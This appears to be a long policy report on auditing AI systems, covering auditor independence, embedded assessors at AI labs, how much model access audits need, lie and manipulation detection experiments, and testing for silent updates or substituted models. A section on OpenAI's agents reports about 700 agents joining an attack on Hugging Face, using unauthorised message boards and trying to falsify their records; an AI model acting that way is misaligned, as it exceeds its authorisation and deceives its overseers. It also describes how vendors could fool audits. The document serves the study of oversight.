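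For AI, the experiment is good evidence that an assessor's findings can depend on the terms of the job, even when the staff and measuring equipment stay the same. It is also a warning about unenforced rules. But it doesn't show which of the four changes mattered, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because without backchecks a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor, and without assignment an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

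Pollution is also easier to audit than much of what the AI Act requires. A second team can measure the same chimney a week later and compare the two readings. It could check Rank's impact ratios the same way, but two careful assessors might honestly disagree about whether recruiters' oversight is "effective", and a backcheck would not show which of them had been lenient. And the plants reduced their pollution under a regulator that could close them or cut off their electricity. New York's hiring law doesn't require anyone to act on a low impact ratio, so more truthful audits there might have less effect on the tools.

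### Competition among vehicle inspectors

Evidence from car inspections suggests that letting in more assessment firms can make assessors more lenient. This matters for AI certification, where a shortage of assessors is one of the main complaints and letting in more firms is the natural answer. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests that private firms carried out for American states at more than 11,000 facilities. Firms with more competitors passed cars at higher rates, and firms were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

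Competition normally gives customers more of what they want, and drivers usually want to pass their emissions tests. Bennett and colleagues argue that the danger of lenient testing is greatest where rules restrict competition on price, because leniency is then one of the few ways left for testing firms to compete. They cite economic theory suggesting that a single supplier could be less corrupt than two rivals.

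These patterns come from records rather than an experiment, so they are weaker evidence than the Gujarat study. Areas with many garages may differ from other areas in ways that also affect how many cars pass. The comparison with AI is imperfect too, since nobody chooses a car because of the garage that tested it, whereas a buyer of Rank might prefer a certificate from a firm known to be strict. Competition might reward strictness if buyers could tell strict certifiers from lenient ones, but at present they mostly can't. The study therefore gives a reason to worry about having many certifiers only if vendors choose among them.

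### Notified bodies and New York's auditors

The table applies the five parts to four arrangements for assessing AI. In the last one, Anthropic has given a team from METR employee-like access since October 2026.

| | Who chooses | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who may edit the report | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York bias auditor | Vendor or employer | Vendor or employer | City rules set a minimum | The employer publishes only a summary | The city, if it reviews the summary |
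| EU notified body | Provider | Provider | AI Act | Only the notified body | National authority |
| EU notified body working for the AI Office | Commission | Provider | AI Act | Only the notified body | National authority and AI Office |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic may redact | No official body |

Article 31 of the AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider it assesses, of the provider's competitors, and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body's managers and assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and it may not offer consultancy that could compromise its judgment. For example, a notified body could not write a face recognition company's risk register and later assess it.

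These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest but leave the two that Gujarat's old system had. The provider chooses among the notified bodies designated for its type of system, and it pays the fee. The Act makes it harder to shop around after a failure, because notified bodies must tell one another which certificates they have refused. But a provider can still start with the body reputed to be the most lenient, and then there may never be a refusal to report.

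The assessments that the AI Office oversees are closer to the Gujarat design, because the Commission chooses the notified body, although the provider still pays it. A provider has less power over an assessor it can't replace, particularly if someone else fixes the fee in advance. If the provider and the assessor negotiate the fee, the provider can still press for a cheap and quick assessment. A large certifier may also hope to sell the same company other certificates, for which the company can choose any certifier.

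### Assessors inside AI companies

Companies that build the most capable models have begun to invite assessors in. Six METR employees work with Anthropic's internal tools, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. The company can't veto what they publish, as Boero emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), though it can require redactions.

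METR's funding makes it more independent than almost any other assessor in this field. It relies mainly on donations, takes no money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept a significant amount of free model use from these companies.

In November 2026 METR published its first major findings under the arrangement, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its right to redact and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing.

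The right to disclose redactions is valuable because readers otherwise can't tell an edited report from a complete one. But readers who can't see the evidence still have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and they can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or spares the company embarrassment. Someone outside both organisations would have to read the full text to determine which.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic doesn't use redaction to suppress criticism. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, the assessors agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They also said that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, which an assessor that wanted only to please Anthropic would have left out.

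Critics doubt that METR is independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

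Gyges wrote this in September, before METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. That disagreement weakens the suggestion that friends won't criticise each other, but the point about revocation still holds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it does need its permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that the need for good relations with the companies shaped the process, which included a "silent exit option". If an assessment can end without an announcement, the public sees only completed assessments, much as New Yorkers see only the bias audits that employers chose to post.

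Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises the more familiar question of who pays the assessor. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company, and that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. There are also no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they must report.

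Accenture has many other clients and would damage its reputation if it hid a serious problem. Still, the arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own condition that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally.

OpenAI followed in November 2026 with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), but the company can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because a warning published three months after a model's release is of little use to people deciding whether to adopt it. Having four assessors helps only where their scopes overlap, because otherwise none of them can notice what another has missed.

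Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary AI commitments from September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) also reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so auditors may agree their terms before anyone has settled what they should audit against. Anthropic says it has pledged to partner with external "auditors or evaluators", which could include organisations it already works with. If the companies choose the auditors, pay them and negotiate the scope, the commitment will reproduce most of Gujarat's old system, but without a regulator that can decertify auditors.

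### Proposed remedies

Under **pooled payment**, vendors would pay a levy instead of paying their auditors directly. Sellers of hiring tools, for example, might each pay a small percentage of their sales into a fund, which would pay auditors a flat fee. Someone would have to run the fund, and vendors would object to paying for the inspection of their competitors. The Gujarat experiment doesn't show how to overcome this, because the researchers raised the pool's money themselves. But vendors already pay for individual audits, and a levy proportional to sales would cost a small vendor less than a fixed fee.

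**Random assignment** stops a vendor from choosing a lenient assessor. It works well when assessors are interchangeable, as Gujarat's pollution auditors roughly were, but an assessor drawn at random might know nothing about hiring software. A list of assessors accredited for each type of product would solve most of that problem, and a vendor could have the right to reject a firm that also works for a competitor. For the most advanced AI models, the list might include only a few firms. A developer could then cultivate good relations with all of them, and random assignment would achieve little.

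The argument for **rotation**, which forces a vendor to change assessors every few years, is that familiarity makes people less critical. But new assessors need time to learn a complicated product, and they are easiest to mislead in their first year. Overlapping the old and new teams for a few months would help. A bigger problem is that if the vendor also chooses the next assessor, a reputation for leniency still helps assessors win work. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and its audits were still unreliable.

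**An overseer of auditors** exists in American finance. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit corporation. Duflo and colleagues note that this corporation decides who may perform audits, investigates auditors and sets fines. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also argued for compulsory rotation at the time, but the reform did not include it.

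An overseer of AI auditors would find it hard to punish an auditor for a bad method when the field hasn't agreed on a good one, which is the problem Cotra describes. It could start by checking findings that others can reproduce. If it recalculated a random 20% of bias audits from the original data, an auditor who falsified ten audits would have about an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). The New York Comptroller did something similar on a small scale when it rechecked the city's own reviews. For AI developers, an overseer could also read the unredacted reports and check whether the redactions were justified.

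**Liability** would make assessors pay for careless work. They might respond by promising less, such as by giving limited rather than reasonable assurance, and small firms might leave the market. Compulsory insurance and a cap on damages would ease both problems. Article 31 already requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless a member state takes on the risk. Insurers would also have a reason to ask assessors how they work.

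But lawsuits are slow, as the victims of PIP's implants found, and they begin only after someone notices the harm, which a rejected job applicant can rarely do.

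## How much access an assessor needs

An assessor who is free to report a fault in Rank still has to find it, and whether she can depends on what Tarnbrook lets her see. Vendors and assessors have argued for years about how deeply assessors should be able to inspect a model. They have paid less attention to how many tests assessors can run and how much time they have, which matter more for some claims.

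### From public pages to interviews

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With *black-box* access, an assessor can submit inputs and study the outputs. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings. *White-box* access gives the assessor full access to them and lets her train the model further. *Outside-the-box* access covers the material around the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

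The inner workings are mostly numbers. A neural network passes each input through a series of layers. Its *weights* are numbers fixed during training, and its *activations* are the numbers that each layer produces for a particular input. A language model also calculates a probability for every word it could write next, which customers usually don't see. Applied to Rank, the levels look like this:

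| Access | What the assessor gets | A claim she can test | What she can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pages | Website, published audit summaries | The published figures are for the version on sale | How Rank behaves |
| Queries | Scores for applications she submits | Rank selects men and women at similar rates | Faults that her applications don't trigger |
| Output probabilities | How strongly the model favoured each answer | Rank is right more often when it is more confident | What the confidence is based on |
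| Activations | The model's internal numbers for each application | The model doesn't infer an applicant's sex from her hobbies | Abilities that her applications don't bring out |
| Weights | The whole model, which she can alter and retrain | A fault that Tarnbrook removed doesn't return after a little more training | Where the fault came from |
| Data and documents | Training data, code, internal tests | The test applications weren't in the training data | Work that nobody recorded |
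| Staff | Interviews | Somebody reviews the risks before each release | What staff don't know or won't admit |

Access to a lower row of the table doesn't always include access to the rows above it. For example, an assessor with all of Tarnbrook's documents but no login couldn't measure a selection rate.

Time also limits what an assessor can check. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one of three dimensions of access, along with access to the model and information about it. Outside evaluators have had anything from no time before a model's release to more than 20 working days. Two organisations that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had less than a week. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but has little time to design new ones or check whether a strange result came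 from the model or from a bug in her own code.

### The dispute over black-box audits

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. Queries give an auditor evidence about the actual system, whatever technology it uses, and let her test cases that haven't come up yet. She can also repeat queries more easily than she could with a human decision-maker.

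Casper and colleagues consider queries useful but inadequate for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so she may never find the rare phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour. She also can't study a system's components separately. If Rank removes names from applications before scoring them, she can't tell from its scores whether the model itself treats names neutrally, which would matter if an update broke the filter. A vendor that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

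White-box access helps with some of these problems. The auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would alter the output most, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing. She can also retrain the model slightly to see whether a dormant ability appears.

Some companies have argued for less access. When lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

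The two papers are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary but not sufficient. But neither reports how much each further level of access improves an audit, so it is hard to tell whether a vendor's refusal to grant more access prevents a sound audit or only makes the auditor's work harder.

### An experiment on access, data and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) offer a way to measure how much access an assessor needs. They compare three things an auditor might ask for: deeper access to the model, more data (in the form of queries) and more computing power.

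In their framework, a small neural network called a *probe* stands in for the auditor. The researchers choose a property to audit, such as unequal treatment of two groups, and a way to score the result. They train the probe on examples with known answers, using only the information an auditor would have, and test it on new examples. They repeat this for every combination of access, queries and probe size, and look for combinations that score equally well. If an audit with less access and more queries scores as well as one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor could give up some access in return for more queries.

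**Estimating a fairness gap.** The fairness gap is the difference between the share of one group that a system selects and the share of another. In the earlier example, Rank selected 30% of men and 24% of women, a gap of 0.06. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data, rewarding some for a large gap and penalising others. They gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate.

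More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was at least moderately large. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries.

The gap is a difference between two averages of the system's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. Her main problem is chance. If she submits *n* applications from men and *n* from women, the standard error of the gap she measures (its typical chance error) is:

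√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ *n* + 0.24 × 0.76 ÷ *n*)

With 50 applications from each group, this is about 0.09, which is larger than the gap itself. With 5,000 from each, it is about 0.009. If she saw Rank's activations for the first hundred applications, she would still learn little about the thousands she hadn't submitted.

**Detecting manipulated answers.** A dishonest developer can answer a query with the model's response to a different input. For example, an auditor might submit an application that Rank would reject, and Tarnbrook's server might return the result for a similar one that Rank accepts. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they chose a similar input that the classifier labeled the opposite way with about the same confidence.

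They scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.50.

The AUROC stayed at about 0.50 when the probe received only the classifiers' final predictions, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Adding the classifiers' raw scores raised it by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, and the first hidden layer by another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but only when the probe received more than the final predictions.

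An auditor can't tell from "accept" alone that the application was switched, because "accept" is a plausible answer to almost any application. The layer nearest the input probably retains details that later layers have discarded, and these details don't match the application the auditor sent.

The result also depends on how skilfully the developer cheats. When the researchers didn't match the confidence of the two inputs, the raw score alone gave almost perfect detection. Their simulated developer handed over genuine activations for the wrong input. A developer that could invent convincing activations would be harder to catch, although keeping many layers consistent is more difficult than changing one answer.

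The last task was to detect lies told by four real language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. In an existing collection of transcripts, users had asked the models whether simple statements were true, such as whether Bishkek is a city. Hidden instructions told the models either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received each question and reply, but not the instructions.

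| What the auditor has | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Text, probabilities and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

These are AUROC scores for the largest probe, averaged over the four models. With access to one hidden layer, 100 transcripts gave slightly better results than 3,000 transcripts without hidden-layer access, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. But how well access made up for having fewer transcripts varied by model. For Mistral's model, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities (0.88) did better than 100 with a hidden layer (0.85). A regulator that set an access rule after testing one model could therefore require too much or too little access for another.

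A lie detector that scores 0.98 can still produce mostly false alarms when lies are rare. It might catch 93% of lies and wrongly flag 7% of honest replies. If 10 replies in 10,000 were lies, it would flag about nine of them, along with roughly 700 honest replies.

The detectors also did much worse on unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues tried them on models that denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, chose a wrong option on a multiple-choice test, or misdescribed their own character. With all the layers and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the multiple-choice lies, two of the three models were close to chance. More training transcripts often made the results worse, perhaps because the detectors had learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which may be absent when a model lies for other reasons.

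### What the results change

The results differ because the claims require different evidence. A fairness gap is a property of the outputs. Manipulation is a mismatch between the auditor's input and the computation that produced the answer, and a lie is a mismatch between the reply and what the model would otherwise answer. An auditor who sees only outputs has little or no direct evidence of either mismatch.

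These results qualify the 2024 argument. For estimating an impact ratio, Google's preference for auditing inputs and outputs looks reasonable, and an auditor with a limited budget should ask for more applications before activations. For detecting lies, one layer gave most of the benefit, so grey-box access might work almost as well as white-box access. But the manipulation task supports Casper and colleagues' warning that vendors can doctor their answers. It also weakens the claim in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice. The fairness result is vulnerable to the same manipulation, because thousands of queries produce a precise but useless estimate if the vendor has doctored the answers.

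The experiment differs greatly from a real audit. The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks had five inputs each and were trained on synthetic data, whereas Rank processes whole CVs. The lie detectors worked on larger models but used benchmark transcripts. An auditor would also need many examples of known lies or manipulation to train a probe, and a vendor is unlikely to supply them.

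The scores also depend on which probes the researchers chose. They searched a range of designs, but an untested method might do better with the same resources, so a poor score doesn't prove that an audit is impossible. Their main charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination, and an auditor with a single attempt couldn't count on matching that result.

The experiment also didn't test the kinds of access that much of the 2024 argument relied on. Its deepest level of access was to the model's activations, and it didn't include retraining the model, reading its training data or interviewing its developers. Small gains from deeper access are therefore no reason to refuse an auditor the documents.

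### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

An assessor can also have deep access but permission to answer only a few questions. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

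The assessors spent six days at OpenAI's premises and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the AI agents' reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. This access let the assessors reconstruct how the agents divided up the work and tried to falsify their own records, almost none of which they could have learned by querying a finished product.

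But OpenAI set the dates, and the investigation covered seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to prevent another. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a broader pattern, although OpenAI had disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

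If OpenAI hadn't invited the investigators back after the two days on site originally planned, the public would have had an account based on a much smaller selection of transcripts. At first, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their third visit, they received a much fuller set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR significantly expanded and revised its report after each return visit.

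The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR believes a thorough investigation needs: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or environments, staff interviews and automated searches of the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators had interviews and nearly complete transcripts, but they couldn't run the main model, and questions about its training were out of scope. OpenAI could truthfully say the incident was independently investigated, but a customer couldn't learn from the report whether OpenAI's safeguards now work.

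### Secrets, privacy and security

Companies have reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Even ordinary queries carry some risk, because outsiders have used them to extract training data and to train cheaper imitations. Privacy is a particular problem for a tool like Rank if it was trained on real people's applications, because the applicants sent them to an employer, not to an auditor.

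The security objection is strongest for the most capable models. Evaluators sometimes need a version without safeguards, to see what the model can do if somebody gets around them. A dishonest evaluator could use that version to plan a cyberattack, and leaked details of a safety filter would help others evade it. Protecting against these risks takes staff time, which may be scarce just before a release.

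One option is a remote interface, which keeps the model on the vendor's servers and runs the auditor's analysis there. She can examine activations or retrain a copy but cannot take the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. It protects the model well, but the vendor operates the interface, so the auditor has to trust that the activations it returns are real. Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware may eventually reduce that need, though they are still costly and awkward to use with large models.

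On-site review suits documents and data. The vendor can provide a reading room, issue accounts that expire automatically, and log every file the auditor opens. Banks and drug manufacturers already admit inspectors under similar arrangements. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise what the auditors may not read. The summaries would need checking. METR's team relied on AI agents to read the OpenAI transcripts, and the agents made errors that the team didn't notice for some time.

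Staged access limits how much a vendor reveals by matching the assessor's access to the stakes. Charnock and colleagues propose queries and minimal information for a minor update, partial access to the model's internals for a significant jump in capability, and full access when the decision to release a model depends on the result. Annex VII of the AI Act also grants access in stages, and allows access to the model's parameters only as a last resort.

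In the manipulation experiment, the final answers gave no sign of trouble, so an auditor who had to justify deeper access would never have got it. She could avoid this by agreeing with the vendor beforehand that she may inspect the activations for a random sample of her queries, whether or not anything looks wrong. If the vendor can't tell in advance which queries she will inspect, it risks exposure every time it switches an answer.

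Tarnbrook might accept all of these terms and still be unable to meet them, because Rank's language model belongs to an AI lab. The lab may provide word probabilities but is unlikely to give a small customer's auditor access to the model's activations. The logistics company can ask now what Tarnbrook's written agreement with the lab under Article 25 will allow. If the agreement allows only queries, the auditor should at least get enough queries to measure Rank's selection rates properly, and her report should state that she couldn't check whether the answers were genuine.

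## Testing the product from outside

The logistics company can test Rank without seeing inside the model by opening a trial account, submitting applications and counting the results. The conclusions it can draw depend on how many applications it submits, which ones it chooses, and whether it tests the same Rank its recruiters will use.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the company submits 300 old applications, and Rank reads every applicant's work history correctly. Rank may still misread others. If it misread 1% of applications, the chance of 300 correct results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but it can't claim anything stronger.

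The general rule comes from asking which failure rate *p* would produce *n* clean trials only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Thirty trials with no failures support the claim that the failure rate is below 10%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. One failure in 300 trials would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. If Rank scores 900,000 applications a month across all its customers, a failure rate just under 1% means it misreads almost 9,000 of them.

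The rule also holds only if the trials are independent. If all 300 applicants used the same CV template, the company has learned little about how the product handles other templates.

Impact ratios need far more data. Suppose Rank selects 20% of men and 17% of women in a test, a ratio of 0.85. Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty on the logarithm of the ratio, because a ratio can't fall below zero but can rise a long way above one, which makes its chance errors lopsided. On the log scale they are roughly symmetrical, and the 95% interval is:

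ln(*p*₁ ÷ *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √((1 − *p*₁) ÷ (*n*₁*p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) ÷ (*n*₂*p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *n*₁ are the selection rate and number of women, and *p*₂ and *n*₂ are the same figures for men. With 200 applicants in each group, the square root is about 0.21, so the interval runs from −0.576 to 0.251. Converting back from logarithms gives 0.56 to 1.28.

| Applicants in each group | 95% interval for the ratio | What the buyer can conclude |
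|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.56 to 1.28 | Rank might favour either sex |
| 5,000 | 0.78 to 0.92 | Rank selects women less often, but the ratio could be on either side of 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 to 0.90 | The ratio is probably at least 0.80 |

A vendor that reports "0.85, above the four-fifths threshold" from 400 applicants has given very little evidence that its product meets the threshold. Few buyers could assemble the 20,000 applicants needed to determine whether it does.

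A buyer with 400 old applications can learn more from them by submitting each twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Suppose Rank treats both versions alike in 360 cases, recommends only the man in 30 and recommends only the woman in 10. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 450 such tests. The method works with so few applications because it compares each one with itself, which removes the differences between applicants.

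However, this experiment measures something narrower than the impact ratio does. If Rank deletes names before scoring, the scores in every pair will match, even when Rank marks applicants down for career breaks, which women take more often.

### Which applications, and how many attempts

The intervals above account only for random sampling error, not for error from testing the wrong people. If the company tests Rank on 5,000 well-formatted English CVs from office staff, the result may be precise but still wrong for warehouse applicants in Rotterdam, many of whom send a photograph of a CV in Dutch or Polish.

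A better test uses a random sample of the company's own recent applications, including incomplete and badly scanned ones. The company should also report results for each kind of job, since pooling them can hide a disparity. If few people over 60 have applied, the company can add applications from older people and report those results separately, because including them in the average would make it less representative of the applications the company actually receives.

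A vendor can also get a passing result by testing repeatedly. Suppose Rank's true selection rates are 20% for men and 15% for women, a ratio of 0.75. A test with 200 applicants in each group would give a ratio above 0.80 about 38% of the time. If Tarnbrook tested five equally unfair versions on separate samples, the chance that at least one would exceed 0.80 would be about 91%. With 5,000 applicants in each group, the chance would fall to about 7% for one version and 31% for five.

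This can happen without anyone cheating. Tarnbrook's engineers might adjust the model after each bad result, see 0.83 on the fifth attempt and sincerely believe they had fixed the problem. The remedy is to choose the version first, then test it once more on applications that weren't used to choose it. A buyer can run that test on its own data, which Tarnbrook has never seen.

### When the product changes after the test

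Tarnbrook decides whether its own updates require a new legal assessment, but the AI lab that supplies Rank's language model can also change the model, and Tarnbrook may not notice.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven of them publish numerical safety results, and all nine offer dated or versioned model names. But none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the published evaluation. A model can also change while its name stays the same. For example, "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

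Outsiders may lack permission to run their own checks. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either explicitly or through broad bans on competing uses that could cover benchmarking.

The best evidence on how often models change comes from a simple experiment in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one company over the internet) and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first words of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly from hour to hour, but a change to the model usually shifts them further and permanently.

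In just over four months, the researchers identified 37 suspected changes at 29 of the endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and which customers might expect to stay the same. When they asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details.

The method may flag a change that doesn't matter, since it can detect a single step of further training, which might not alter any hiring recommendation. It also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it needs the probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, provided. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that uses only the words of the replies. It looks for inputs where the model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers,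 so that even a small change to the model can change the reply.

The logistics company could apply the same idea to Rank by submitting the same 200 old applications every month, including many that scored close to the cut-off for an interview. It would first need to submit them several times on one day to find out how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. If 3 of the 200 recommendations normally flip between runs and 25 flip in March, something has changed, and the company can ask Tarnbrook what. Until it gets an answer, it shouldn't rely on its earlier results.

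### Whether the seller supplies the model it names

A model can also differ from the advertised one from the start. Large models are expensive to run, so a company that sells access to one can save money by answering with a smaller model or with a compressed copy that stores its numbers less precisely. Tarnbrook could unknowingly buy access to such a substitute, make the substitution itself, or do both.

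*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes an early test for such substitution. The researchers gave the same prompts to a seller's endpoint and to a reference copy of the model that they ran themselves, collecting about ten replies per prompt from each. They then counted how many characters matched, position by position, between pairs of replies. If replies from the two sources resemble each other less than replies from the same source do, the seller is probably running something different. They estimated how large a gap chance alone would produce by comparing the reference copy with itself many times.

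In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from Meta's published versions. Some differed from the original as much as an entirely different model would. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this and said that no company saw the work before publication. The differences don't prove dishonesty, since compression, a watermark or a mistake in the settings can also change the output.

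In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied three popular unofficial resellers, which sell access to well-known models without disclosing where they get it. They asked each endpoint questions chosen to bring out differences between models and matched the replies to a database of known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 appeared to be running a model other than the one advertised. At two of the resellers, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled a small open-weight model from the GLM family.

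Errors in the test are unlikely to explain why it flagged 11 of the 24 endpoints. On endpoints that the researchers set up themselves, the test wrongly flagged 3% of those without a substitution and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-positive rate, it would flag about one endpoint in 24 if none had a substitution. But the researchers chose the three resellers partly for their popularity and excluded official cloud services, so 11 in 24 isn't an estimate for the whole market.

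Their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash also show that a buyer who checks only a model's identity can miss a large difference in accuracy. The identity test matched this model correctly at all three resellers, but the model answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service and only about 37% through the resellers. The researchers couldn't determine the cause.

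Newer tests are much cheaper. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the fact that models asked to pick a random number, letter or colour choose some answers more often than others. They put five such questions to an endpoint 50 times each and compare the answers with 5,000 from a trusted source. For the four models whose costs they calculated, an audit reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five US cents. The test doesn't work without the trusted source, and a harmless change in settings can cause a false positive.

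A dishonest seller can make detection harder in two ways. It can recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warned. Strange requests, such as 50 demands for a random colour, are easy to recognise. The seller can also substitute the cheap model only some of the time.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, studied sellers that answer one request in ten with a substitute model. It adapted two earlier tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, to allow for the different settings honest sellers use. With 200 requests, neither test detected the substitution at all.

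The company's own method calculates how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it, then counts the extreme cases. In 13 of 16 situations, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting that a different model had been substituted. It never detected the substitution in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. The auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model, so the method can't be used on closed models such as Claude and GPT.

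Compressed copies of a model can also be hard to detect. In an experiment with a very small model, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that one kind of question exposed the compressed version in 42% of replies, while another kind exposed it in only 6%. A seller using a compressed copy could therefore pass a test because the auditor chose the wrong kind of question.

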